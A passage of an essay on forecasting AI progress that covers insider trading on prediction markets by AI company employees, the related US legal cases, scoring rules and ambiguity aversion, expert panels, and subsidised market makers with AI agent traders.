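The rest of the evidence comes from trading records. Polymarket's international platform settles trades on a blockchain, a public ledger, so anyone can see the bets but not who placed them. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, looked at OpenAI-themed events since March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades. It considered each account's age, trading history and investment size, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*. In one cluster, 13 new accounts bet $309,486 on OpenAI's browser shortly before its launch.

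Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes a smaller case, in which a handful of accounts bet in December 2025 that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. The company released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made a combined profit of over $13,000.

Nobody has publicly tied any of these wallets to an employee. The 13 new wallets could belong to 13 people or to one, and a trader who has just heard a rumour might also quickly open an account and bet heavily. Unusual Whales has a commercial interest in the subject. In January 2026 it launched a product with Polymarket that helps customers spot potential insiders, as Kirui (2026) reported in *Unusual Whales Extends Insider Radar to Prediction Markets With “Unusual Predictions”*.

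Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* reports that about 85% of the trades flagged by Polysights, another detection service, won. How strongly this suggests inside knowledge depends on what the traders paid. Ordinary traders with no inside knowledge would do as well if they paid an average of 85 cents for contracts that pay $1. An 85% success rate would be far above what the price implied if the average was 20 cents.

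The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group, dealt with this problem by looking only at large bets on outcomes that the market gave a 35% chance or less. NDTV's *Inside "Orcas"* reports that the group found 152 wallets betting on military events that won 97.2% of the time on average and made $8 million in total. But the group chose these wallets partly for their success, and it accepts that some may have been lucky. Its method also missed Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US soldier whom prosecutors accuse of betting on secret plans to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. He had built up his position too slowly to stand out.

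At least one AI company employee has bet on inside information, and others probably have, but the number is unknown. The 77 positions amount to only about two a month, but anyone who posts a price on an open market is still at risk, because a single insider with enough money can take every bet offered at that price.

### Which questions insiders can answer

Fear of betting against insiders is reasonable for some questions about AI and excessive for others. In the earlier example, an expert with a 30% forecast posted prices to 20 readers who knew the outcome and 10 who would trade for unrelated reasons.

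Suppose the 20 readers have only a hint, which points the right way with probability a whatever the outcome. They sell to the expert if the hint is bad for the milestone and buy if it is good. Someone is then more likely to sell if AI will miss the milestone than if it will pass, by a factor of

(10 + 20a) / (10 + 20(1 − a))

The break-even prices in the table come from dividing the expert's odds of 3/7 by this factor for a sale and multiplying them by it for a purchase. The values of a are invented, but they show how quickly the danger shrinks as inside knowledge becomes less useful.

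| Question | How often the insiders' hint is right | Expert buys at or below | Expert sells at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the company release its model this week? | 100% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Will its unreleased model pass a difficult test this year? | 75% | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Will AI have transformed the economy by 2045? | 52% | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Inside knowledge gives AI company employees a decisive advantage in bets on release dates, and some of them can also change the date to suit their bets. Their knowledge is most reliable in the last few days before a release, because plans slip.

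AI company employees may have seen an unreleased model's test results months before anyone else. That gives them a substantial advantage in betting, but they can still lose if an outside examiner runs a different version of the test or the company never releases the model.

An insider's advantage nearly disappears in bets that run for decades. On Alexander's timeline, the chance that AGI has arrived rises by a little over two percentage points a year between 2034 and 2045. An employee who learned something that brought the whole timeline forward by a year would therefore raise their probability of AGI by 2045 by only about two points. Other traders' doubts about how society will use AI would matter far more.

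### Company rules and the law

OpenAI's policy forbids employees to use its confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets". Google called its engineer's alleged bets a serious breach of its policies, even though the tool he used was open to all employees. Other firms' rules may be less clear. *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, urges companies to check whether their rules on insider trading and confidentiality cover such bets.

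These policies do not ban all betting. Under the wording OpenAI gave, an employee could bet on a rival's product or on the economy in 2040, provided they used nothing confidential. Polymarket's rules, which it rewrote in 2026, go further by excluding anyone who might have confidential information about a contract or could influence its outcome. That would keep out many employees who know nothing useful.

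The law is less settled. In 2011 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, finalised an anti-fraud rule modelled on the one that prosecutors use against insider trading in shares. It applies to people who misappropriate information by trading on it in breach of a duty to its owner. A forecaster who has studied public evidence more carefully than others breaches no such duty. The CFTC now uses the rule against insiders on prediction markets, though the lawyer de Silva (2026), in *CFTC Trading Rule Can't Police Prediction Markets Yet*, doubts that it is ready for this use.

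Van Dyke's case will test it. Prosecutors allege that he helped plan the operation against Maduro, staked about $33,000 in 13 bets in the week before the operation, and made about $410,000. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers contend that he could not have known such bets were illegal. His trial is due to begin on 7 December, according to Infobae's *La defensa del exmilitar acusado de apostar con información sobre la detención* (2026). ABC Audio's *Tentative trial date set for soldier who allegedly made $400,000* (2026) reports that it would be the first US trial for insider trading on a prediction market.

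On 26 October the court refused to dismiss the charges and held that commodities law covers trading on misappropriated information. Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) explains that the judge left it to the trial to decide whether the bets were swaps. Swaps include contracts whose payments depend on events with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. If the bets were not swaps, much of the commodities case could fail. The wire fraud charge raises the separate question of whether the secret counts as property, which for a company's secrets depends on their commercial value.

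On 10 November, another judge in the same district decided in a preliminary ruling that sports bets are not swaps. The Block's *New York federal judge denies Novig's injunction bid* (2026) reports that New York may therefore apply its gambling laws to Novig, a sports prediction market. A bet on the release of a leading AI model looks more like a swap than a bet on a football match does, because a release can affect a company's revenue and its rivals' share prices. Bets on the most-searched person of the year are harder to classify as swaps. Spagnuolo's lawyers argue that if those bets are swaps, so are charity raffle tickets.

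The CFTC has been extending its control over event contracts. On 23 November it published a rule on how markets must report data about these contracts, with a guidebook on information that identifies traders (National Law Review, *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). On 4 December it finalised a second rule, which asserts its power to approve certain controversial contracts. Keely (2026), in *CFTC Rule Adds New Twist To Prediction Markets' Legal Brawl*, expects this to complicate the fight with the states over sports betting. Better data on traders would make insiders easier to catch, but perhaps not on Polymarket's international platform, which is banned in the US and nominally run by an entity in Panama. An employer can dismiss an insider for betting however the courts rule.

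### Experts who know too much to bet

Most employees presumably follow the rules. Those who have seen the results expect to win but decline to bet because the information belongs to their employer, while outsiders decline because they fear losing to someone who knows more.

Better odds can therefore tempt the outsider but not the insider. An outsider who refuses to buy a ticket at 25 cents may well buy it at 5. A scrupulous employee who knows the ticket will pay $1 won't buy it at one cent or sell it at 99. This looks like a refusal range from 0 to 1, although the employee has no doubt about the probability. The same person might happily bet on an election. Employees' published forecasts also need careful interpretation, because an employee who can't reveal what they have seen may publish a number based only on public evidence, or stay silent.

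Insiders may have to decline more bets than the rules require in order to keep a secret. Suppose a researcher bets on AI with friends but declines whenever they have seen relevant results at work. The friends would soon learn that a refusal means the company has such results. To avoid revealing this, the researcher has to decline every bet on the subject, including those on which they know no more than their friends.

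Placing a bet can reveal even more, however small the stake and even if the winnings go to charity. While Spagnuolo was allegedly betting under the name AlphaRaccoon, Discord users pointed others to the account, according to KIOS's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026). Hours before the strikes on Iran in June 2025, a suspected insider's bet on US military action drew copycat bets of $200,000 from an automated trader and $100,000 from a large investor. The judge in Van Dyke's case cited reports that foreign adversaries study these markets for clues to American plans.

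Outsiders risk less by betting when insiders stay away. If the rules kept out 18 of the 20 informed readers in the release-date example, the expert could buy at 0.26 and sell at 0.34, instead of 0.12 and 0.56. But if the remaining two each opened ten wallets and traded as much from each as an ordinary reader does, the expert would have to return to 0.12 and 0.56.

On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* disclosed that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found these while testing unreleased models, and told the US government before the public. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards, as The Record reported that month in *UK cyber agency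 confirms new encryption threat*. Anyone who bet on 1 December that AI would find no such weakness by the end of the year could have been betting against company staff and US officials who already knew otherwise. The knowledge was also valuable outside prediction markets, since Bitcoin's price fell sharply on the news.

Some of that information is still private, because the companies did not name the affected algorithms. The people who know which ones they are are best placed to forecast what will break next. They can't bet on an affected algorithm without pointing attackers towards it. Refusing bets on that algorithm alone would also be a hint, so they have to refuse bets on all algorithms.

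## Asking experts for forecasts without an opponent

A sponsor can ask an expert for a probability without finding anyone to bet against them. The sponsor pays the expert by a scoring rule, a formula that sets the payment from the probability the expert states and what then happens. Organisers of forecasting tournaments reward people this way, and many AI experts have taken part.

### Why honesty pays under the quadratic rule

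The best-known formula is the quadratic rule. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published a version of it in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. If an expert reports the probability q, the sponsor pays, in dollars,

1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens, and 1 − q² if it doesn't.

An expert who believes the probability is p expects to receive

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

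The report q appears only in the last term, which is zero when q equals p and lowers the expert's expected payment otherwise. An expert who gives an AI milestone a 30% chance expects 79 cents from reporting 30%, 78 cents from reporting 20% or 40%, and 75 cents from reporting 50%. Economists call a scoring rule proper if people maximize their average payment by reporting their true probability.

A sponsor who uses the quadratic rule fixes the formula in advance and never chooses a side, unlike Gillies's psychologist, who picked a side after hearing the price. The expert therefore has no reason to fear a better-informed opponent. The rule helps employees of AI companies less, because a payment for a forecast based on secret test results is still a personal gain from confidential information.

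Experts can end up competing with one another again if the sponsor pays only the best forecaster. Suppose ten people all believe the milestone has a 30% chance, and a single prize goes to whoever scores best. If nine of them report 30%, the tenth can report 29% and win outright if AI misses the milestone, which has a 70% chance by their own estimate. Somebody else then has a reason to report 28%. Witkowski et al. (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, warn that such contests encourage forecasters to take big risks instead of reporting what they believe.

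### What an ambiguity-averse forecaster reports

The quadratic rule doesn't get an honest best guess from someone who follows the maxmin rule, which means judging each option by its least favorable reasonable probability.

The first step is to find the worst probability for each possible report. The expected payment can also be written as

1 − q² − p(1 − 2q)

If q is below one half, the payment falls as p rises, so the worst case is the top of the forecaster's range. If q is above one half, the worst case is the bottom of the range. A report of exactly one half pays 75 cents whatever happens.

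The second step is to pick the report whose lowest expected payment is highest. The table gives the lowest expected payment, in dollars, for two forecasters.

| Report | Range of 10% to 40% | Range of 10% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 40% | **0.76** | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.75 | **0.75** |
| 60% | 0.66 | 0.66 |

If the forecaster's range is 10% to 40%, the worst case for any report below one half is a probability of 40%, and the best report for that probability is 40%. If the range is 10% to 60%, the worst case for a low report is 60%, so the forecaster gains by raising the report until it reaches one half. Above one half, the worst case becomes 10%, and raising the report further lowers the payment. In general, the forecaster reports the point in their range nearest to one half.

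A forecaster without an opponent is still betting, because reporting 30% instead of 50% has the same result as keeping the certain 75 cents and selling small fractions of a ticket at every price from 50 cents down to 30. A forecaster with a range of 10% to 40% sells only above 40 cents, so they report 40%. One with a range of 10% to 60% won't sell at any of these prices, so they report 50%.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004) proved a general version of this result in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*. Chambers, Healy and Lambert restate it for proper scoring rules in *Dual Scoring* and extend it to other kinds of caution. Under any such rule, the maxmin forecaster reports the probability in their range that would give an honest forecaster the lowest expected earnings. For the quadratic rule, that is the probability closest to one half, because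 a forecaster earns least on average when an event is a toss-up.

The distortion matters most for small risks. An expert paid by the quadratic rule who considered any chance of extinction from 0.25% to 12% reasonable would report 12%. A panel of such experts would give forecasts of extinction far higher than their best guesses.

### Correcting reports and asking for ranges

People who dislike ordinary risk also move their reports towards one half, since that makes the payment more certain. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) developed a correction for this in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*. They first ask each person about events with known probabilities. If someone reports 40% for a known 35% chance, they later read that person's 40% as 35%. The 93 people they tested on known probabilities reported exactly 50% about three times as often as they should have. Those reports are hard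 to correct because an answer of 50% could reflect several different beliefs.

This correction alone would not remove ambiguity aversion. A maxmin forecaster who doesn't dislike ordinary risk reports known probabilities accurately, so the correction would leave their 40% for the AI milestone unchanged. But it does make ambiguity aversion easier to detect. Suppose AI could pass the milestone before 2030, in the 2030s, or later or never, and an expert considers anything from 20% to 45% reasonable for each. If the expert treats each question separately, they report 45% three times, which adds up to 135%. The answers of an expert with a single probability for each outcome would add up to 100%.

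A sponsor could also try to learn the forecaster's whole range. Chambers (2008), in *Proper scoring rules for general decision models*, proved that a maxmin forecaster always reports a probability within their range, and that any point in the range can be elicited by some scoring rule. To find the bottom, the sponsor could pay, for a report of q, 1 + 2q − q² dollars if the event happens and 1 − q² dollars if it doesn't. A report of zero then pays a certain dollar, and a higher report amounts to buying tickets, each worth a dollar if the event happens, at every price up to q. A forecaster with a range of 10% to 60% buys only up to 10 cents, so they report 10%. Under a mirror-image rule, which makes 100% the safe report, the same person reports 60%.

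The sponsor would have to give the two rules to different people, because someone who faced both on the same question could hedge one payment with the other and would do best by reporting 50% both times. Chambers also proved that no single scoring rule is proper for all forecasters of this kind.

It is much simpler to ask experts for the lowest and highest probabilities they consider reasonable, but without a reward they have little reason to think hard about the limits. The question must also be about probabilities, not dates, because an expert who is 90% sure that AI will reach a milestone between 2035 and 2120 may still have one exact probability for every year in between.

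### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check in time

Few experts will work hard for a payment that arrives in 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, faced this problem in 2022 when it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the source of Narayanan and Kapoor's extinction estimates. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked on the tournament's questions for four months, first alone and then in teams. For distant events, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

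In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe a method in which organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups and reward each person according to how close they come to the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to research the question carefully, the best way to match them is to do the same. But if everyone expected the others to answer zero, they would also be rewarded for answering zero. Karger and colleagues show that one forecaster who always researches carefully can prevent this, provided the others know that such a person is taking part and expect careful research to lead everyone to the same answer. In an experiment on questions with checkable answers, people rewarded by reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people rewarded by a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a group with no reward for accuracy.

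Private information causes a different problem here than in betting. A forecaster who has read an obscure foreign article does best to ignore it if the other group hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams don't help with an AI company's secret test results, because an employee on the other team couldn't share them. An employee who knew the results would therefore earn more by predicting what outsiders believe.

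Reciprocal scoring should distort the answers of ambiguity-averse forecasters less than the quadratic rule does. An expert may have no idea how likely AI is to transform the economy by 2045, yet be fairly sure that the other group's median will be between 20% and 40%. If the expert guards against the worst case, they report 30%, the midpoint, instead of shifting their answer towards 50%. But we then learn what the expert thinks others will say, which may tell us little about what the expert believes about AI.

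### How the tournament's AI forecasts have fared

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Forecasters had badly underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts gave it 8.6%. Under a quadratic rule with a maximum of $1, those forecasts would have earned about 5 cents and 16 cents, while a forecast of 50% would have earned 75 cents. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave an average of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%.

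The experts' forecast for the olympiad was close to Christiano's, which was below 8%, and about half of Yudkowsky's. The tournament's rewards and months of discussion therefore produced no better forecast of this event than two people arguing about a possible bet. Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The institute found no clear relation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimate of long-term risks, so the results so far don't show whose extinction estimates to trust.

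After the tournament, the organisers sent participants a survey with no reward for accuracy. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100. No individual can consistently hold both views, since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. If the 78 people who answered each question were the same, some of them must have given inconsistent answers, because the median can't fall unless someone's forecast does. A counterparty who could have traded at those prices would have made a certain profit. Bewley's theory allows people to state such loosely held numbers without being willing to bet on them.

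### The continuing expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a panel of experts who answer new questions about AI every month or so. *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year project, and its first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts. They gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems.

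In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. The definition required AI to outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it did happen, expected it by 2050. Together these figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050 and an even chance a little before 2060.

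The same survey asked experts to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

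The panel's forecasts of catastrophe are much lower than many public warnings. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the experts' chance of an AI-related catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 1% chance by 2050 if progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The latest survey, reported in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered benefits, and the forecasts for rapid progress included a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

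Questions about what a panel will later believe are easy to misread. The survey asked experts what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose rapid progress as the scenario that best matched events. An early report of the 23% result made it look like the probability experts gave to rapid progress by 2030, and the institute corrected its wording after readers, including titotal, objected. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and thinks 90% of the panel would choose that scenario if it came true and 20% would choose it otherwise. If the reward depends on squared error, the expert's best answer is the probability-weighted average of these shares, 37.5%. If it depends on absolute error, the best answer is the median, 20%, so neither rule elicits the expert's 25%.

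### Does joining a panel show that experts fear informed opponents?

Some experts will give a panel a probability but won't bet on it. Fear of better-informed opponents would explain this, since a panel has none. But a panel also removes the risk of losing money, the need to tie it up for years, and the critic who might gloat or dispute the result. Ambiguity-averse experts have no reason to refuse a panel either, because the quadratic rule guarantees them an average payment of at least 75 cents whatever the right probability is, and they get nothing if they refuse. Taking part is therefore weak evidence for the private-information view.

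The numbers that experts report are more informative. An expert who fears only opponents should give the same 30% in public and under the quadratic rule, while one who follows the maxmin rule should move towards 50% under the quadratic rule. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the olympiad doesn't look like such a move, since a maxmin forecaster would report it under the quadratic rule only if they thought no higher probability was reasonable. But the tournament also used other rewards, and people may just state their best guess when little money is involved.

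A sponsor could separate the two explanations better by charging for entry. Suppose a panel pays up to $100 a question by the quadratic rule and charges $77 to enter each one, whatever the subject. An expert who is confident that the probability is 30% expects to receive $79, so they should enter even if other people know much more about AI. They would lose $26 if AI passed the milestone and gain $14 if it didn't. An expert who follows the maxmin rule should stay out if their range is 10% to 60%, because they can count on an average of only $75, or if it is 10% to 40%, because they can count on only $76.

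An expert might also decline because they hate losing money or don't think $2 is worth the trouble. The sponsor could test this by offering the same terms on a draw from an urn in which the expert can see three red balls and seven black ones. An expert who pays to forecast the draw but not the milestone is put off by the milestone's unclear odds, or by how little they feel they know about AI, rather than by an opponent.

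## How prediction markets could draw experts in

The organiser of a forecasting panel pays each expert separately and then has to combine their answers. A prediction market combines traders' forecasts into one price, which any trader can correct for a profit. If the market has no sponsor to fund that profit, it comes from the other traders, and fear of better-informed opponents can drive them away.

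### When traders have to pay each other

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) models how this happens. A dealer posts one price for selling tickets and a lower one for buying them. Some traders are insiders who know the outcome, and the rest trade for other reasons, such as insurance. The dealer can't tell them apart, and can break even only by recovering from the other traders what the insiders take.

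Suppose the public evidence gives an AI milestone a 30% chance, 100 of every 1,000 traders are insiders, and ordinary traders are equally likely to buy or sell at any price. On average, 30 insiders and 450 ordinary traders will buy. If the selling price is A, the dealer loses 1 − A to each of those insiders and gains an average of A − 0.30 from each ordinary buyer. The dealer breaks even when 30(1 − A) = 450(A − 0.30), so A is about 0.34. The same reasoning gives the other prices in the table.

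| Share of traders who are insiders | Dealer buys at | Dealer sells at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

An outside expert who puts the probability at 40% would expect to gain about 6 cents a ticket if 10% of traders were insiders, and about 1 cent if 20% were. At 50%, the expert would neither buy nor sell. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, insiders can also be people who are unusually good at interpreting public information, so a dealer may widen the gap between buying and selling prices to guard against AI experts as well as company employees.

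Ordinary traders also limit what they will pay. Suppose each values a ticket at some amount between nothing and 60 cents, with every amount equally likely, and buys only if the price is lower. If 20% of traders are insiders, the dealer can't break even at any selling price. At 45 cents, for example, out of every 1,000 traders, the dealer would gain $30 from 200 ordinary buyers but lose $33 to 60 insiders. The dealer would lose too many ordinary buyers at a higher price and earn too little from each at a lower one.

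Once such a market closes, it tends to stay closed, because insiders can no longer reveal what they know by trading. The risk of trading against them remains until they leave or the news comes out some other way. Glosten and Milgrom point out that everyone could be better off if the dealer could lose money on some trades and recover it on others.

In a market without a dealer, experts' profits may come from careless bettors. On PredictIt, a political betting site, people trade directly with each other. Groeger (2016), in *The Informational Content of the Limit Order Book*, studied its market on the 2016 Republican caucus in Iowa. About 5% of traders lost more than $400, while fewer than 1% made that much. Few traders changed sides as the vote approached, and Groeger found little sign that traders were coming to agree. Groeger suspects that anonymity and the trades of people who kept losing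 let informed traders hide what they knew. A question about AI in 2045 would probably attract fewer careless bettors than a presidential race, so a sponsor may have to fund the experts' profits.

### A sponsor who pays for better forecasts

Robin Hanson designed an automated market maker for this purpose, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade. Hanson (2007) describes it in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* as a scoring rule that people share. Each trader may replace the current forecast with a new one, receiving the new forecast's score and paying the old one's. The payments in between cancel out, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the first and last forecasts' scores, however many people trade.

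In practice, traders buy tickets. Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, describe an equivalent version that keeps track of a cost function. Let x be the number of tickets sold that pay $1 if AI passes the milestone, and y the number sold that pay $1 if it doesn't. The cost function is

C(x, y) = b ln(e^(x/b) + e^(y/b))

and a trader pays whatever amount their purchase adds to C. The current price of a ticket on the milestone is

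e^(x/b) / (e^(x/b) + e^(y/b))

Each purchase raises this price a little. The sponsor chooses b, and the larger b is, the more tickets traders must buy to move the price by a given amount.

If the program starts with no tickets sold, the sponsor's loss is always less than b ln 2, or about 0.69b. The opening price is then 0.50, and C starts at b ln 2. If AI passes the milestone, the program pays out x dollars and has collected C(x, y) − b ln 2. Since C(x, y) is always greater than x, the payout exceeds the amount collected by less than b ln 2. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives the limit as b ln n for a question with n possible answers.

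A sponsor can also open at another price. According to *LOPMM* (2026), the sponsor then loses b times the logarithm of the ratio of the closing price to the opening price for the outcome that happened. With b at $1,000 and an opening price of 0.30, the sponsor could lose up to $1,204 if AI passes the milestone and up to $357 if it doesn't.

Suppose the price is 0.30, b is $1,000, and an expert believes the chance is 40%. The expert should buy until the price reaches 0.40, because any further ticket would cost more than it is worth to them. The number of tickets this takes is

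1,000 × [ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.30/0.70)] ≈ 442

and they cost

1,000 × ln(0.70/0.60) ≈ $154

The expert expects to get back 0.40 × $442, or about $177, for an average gain of $23. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015) has a general formula that gives the same result. For a trader who believes p and moves the price from q to p, the expected gain is

b × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

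At $100 an hour, $23 pays for about 14 minutes of an expert's time. Paying for 20 hours of research would require a b of about $89,000, and a sponsor who opened the market at 0.50 could lose $61,000. The expert would have to stake nearly $14,000, with a 60% chance of losing it. Waiting for the result makes the trade worse. If the $154 could earn 5% a year after inflation elsewhere, it would grow to $187 in four years, more than the $177 the expert expects from the tickets. A small subsidy might persuade someone to trade on an opinion they already hold about a question that will soon have an answer, but it won't pay for the research needed to form one.

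### Why a subsidy helps with suspicion but not with unclear odds

A larger subsidy can attract an expert who fears that other traders have private information. Suppose an employee of an AI company has seen test results and pushed the price from 0.30 down to 0.20. An outside expert has separate evidence, perhaps about how quickly firms adopt new technology, that is 1.5 times as likely if AI will pass the milestone as if it won't. If the expert accepts 20% as a fair summary of what earlier traders knew, this evidence raises the odds from 1/4 to 3/8, or a probability of about 27%. With b at $1,000, the expert expects to gain about $15 by raising the price to 0.27, even though the employee knows far more.

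The expert can safely make this trade because the program accepts every order, so its acceptance reveals nothing. If the expert keeps the tickets until the result is known, later trades can't reduce the payment. An expert with nothing to add should agree with the current price and loses nothing by staying out. Hanson contrasts this with an ordinary betting market, where it seems irrational for most people to take part.

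An expert who follows the maxmin rule and considers any probability from 10% to 60% reasonable won't trade with the same program at 0.30, because that price is within their range. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2024) proved in *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity* that this holds for any continuous scoring rule under which honesty is the only best answer. A maxmin trader who considers only the current trade leaves the price alone if it is within their range, and otherwise moves it only to the nearest edge. This expert would raise a price of 0.05 to 0.10, or lower a price of 0.80 to 0.60.

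Under the quadratic rule, the safe report for a maxmin forecaster is one half, but in a market the safe choice is to leave the price where it is. A larger subsidy doesn't change this, because it multiplies possible gains and losses by the same factor. The table shows what happens when an expert moves the price from 0.30 to 0.40 in a market that opened at 0.50.

| b | Most the sponsor can lose | Average gain if the expert believes 40% | Worst expected result if the expert's range is 10% to 60% |
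|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $693 | +$23 | −$110 |
| $10,000 | $6,931 | +$226 | −$1,100 |
| $100,000 | $69,315 | +$2,258 | −$10,997 |

If a sponsor raises the subsidy a hundredfold and experts still don't trade, the sponsor can't tell from the price whether they agree with it or find the odds too unclear to bet on.

### Markets full of ambiguity-averse traders

A market can fail to reach the right price even when its traders could work out the answer by pooling what they know. Galanis and colleagues illustrate this with Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. In their example, a ticket pays $1 if Britain votes to leave, and the market opens at a price of $0. One trader knows only whether the government has cancelled the vote, and the other knows only whether the country has voted to remain. Britain has voted to leave, so together they could rule out both of those outcomes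 and would price the ticket at $1.

Suppose both traders start by giving leave, remain and cancellation a probability of 1/3 each. The first trader knows that the vote went ahead and raises the price of leave to 0.50. The second trader already knows that remain did not win, infers from the new price that the vote went ahead, and raises the price to 1.

Now suppose both traders started by considering any probability of leave from 0 to 1/3, with the rest split equally between remain and cancellation. Once the first trader learns that the vote went ahead, their range for leave is 0 to 1/2. The price of 0 is within that range, so they do nothing. They would also have done nothing if the government had cancelled the vote, so the other trader learns nothing and leaves the price at 0 too. This happens however small the highest probability of leave is, as long as the range includes 0.

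The opening price matters. At an opening price of 0.50, the first trader would again have done nothing, but would have cut the price to 0 if the vote had been cancelled. Seeing no trade, the other trader could have worked out that the vote took place and raised the price to 1.

A differently worded ticket can also solve the problem. If it pays out unless the government cancels the vote, the first trader always knows its value and will price it correctly. But Galanis and colleagues proved that when there are three or more possible outcomes, no ticket works for every way knowledge could be spread among the traders. So an organiser who doesn't know what each AI expert has seen can't be sure they have chosen a good question.

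An experiment in Paris tested the theory on 288 people. Pairs of participants took turns to forecast the value of a ticket that paid 100 if a ball drawn from an urn was red. One partner knew whether the ball was blue and the other knew whether it was green, so they could identify a red ball only by learning from each other's forecasts. Some pairs knew that the urn held 30 balls of each colour. Others knew only that, of the 90 balls, between 0 and 30 were red, between 20 and 70 were blue, and between 20 and 70 were green.

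When the ball was red and the opening price was 0, the median final forecast was 70 for pairs who knew the mix and 50 for pairs who didn't, a statistically significant difference. With an opening price of 50, knowing the mix made no significant difference. It also made no significant difference with a ticket that paid on red or green, whose value one partner always knew.

These results only partly support the theory. Unclear odds made the market less accurate, but most people were bolder than the maxmin rule allows. If everyone had followed the rule and considered only the current trade, the pairs with the unclear mix would have stayed at 0, but half of them reached 50 or more. Among these pairs, opening at 50 instead of 0 did not significantly improve forecasts for red balls.

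### AI agents as traders

A $23 profit is too small for a busy expert but could be enough for an AI agent, which can trade cheaply and in many markets. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), teams of three agents traded through a logarithmic market maker. Each agent received private clues, and the team's combined clues settled a yes-or-no question. The four difficulty levels differed in how much an agent had to work out about what the others knew.

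In 1,772 markets run with eight models, the median final price of the correct answer was close to 1 at the two easiest levels, 0.73 at the next, and 0.50 at the hardest, which is no better than chance. In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better at the three easier levels. At the hardest, they failed about as often, but their prices tended to stay near 0.50 where earlier models had been confidently wrong. Stronger models have come out since, so this limit may be out of date.

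The agents had no trouble placing bets but struggled to infer information from other traders' bets, much as Carrillo and Palfrey's students had failed to ask why someone wanted to trade with them. AI agents could make a small market more active and correct obvious mistakes, but a sponsor would still need people with evidence that the agents lack.

### Should the market admit insiders?

Insiders help a market reach the right price quickly. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, raising insiders' share of traders from 10% to 20% roughly doubles the gap between the dealer's buying and selling prices at first. But prices come to reflect nearly everything insiders know in about a quarter of the time, and the gap then almost disappears. Galanis also cites a study by Bossaerts and colleagues of real markets that used Hanson's program. Informed traders were a small minority, and only they earned the profits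 that an informed trader should. Markets with informed traders made better forecasts than markets without them.

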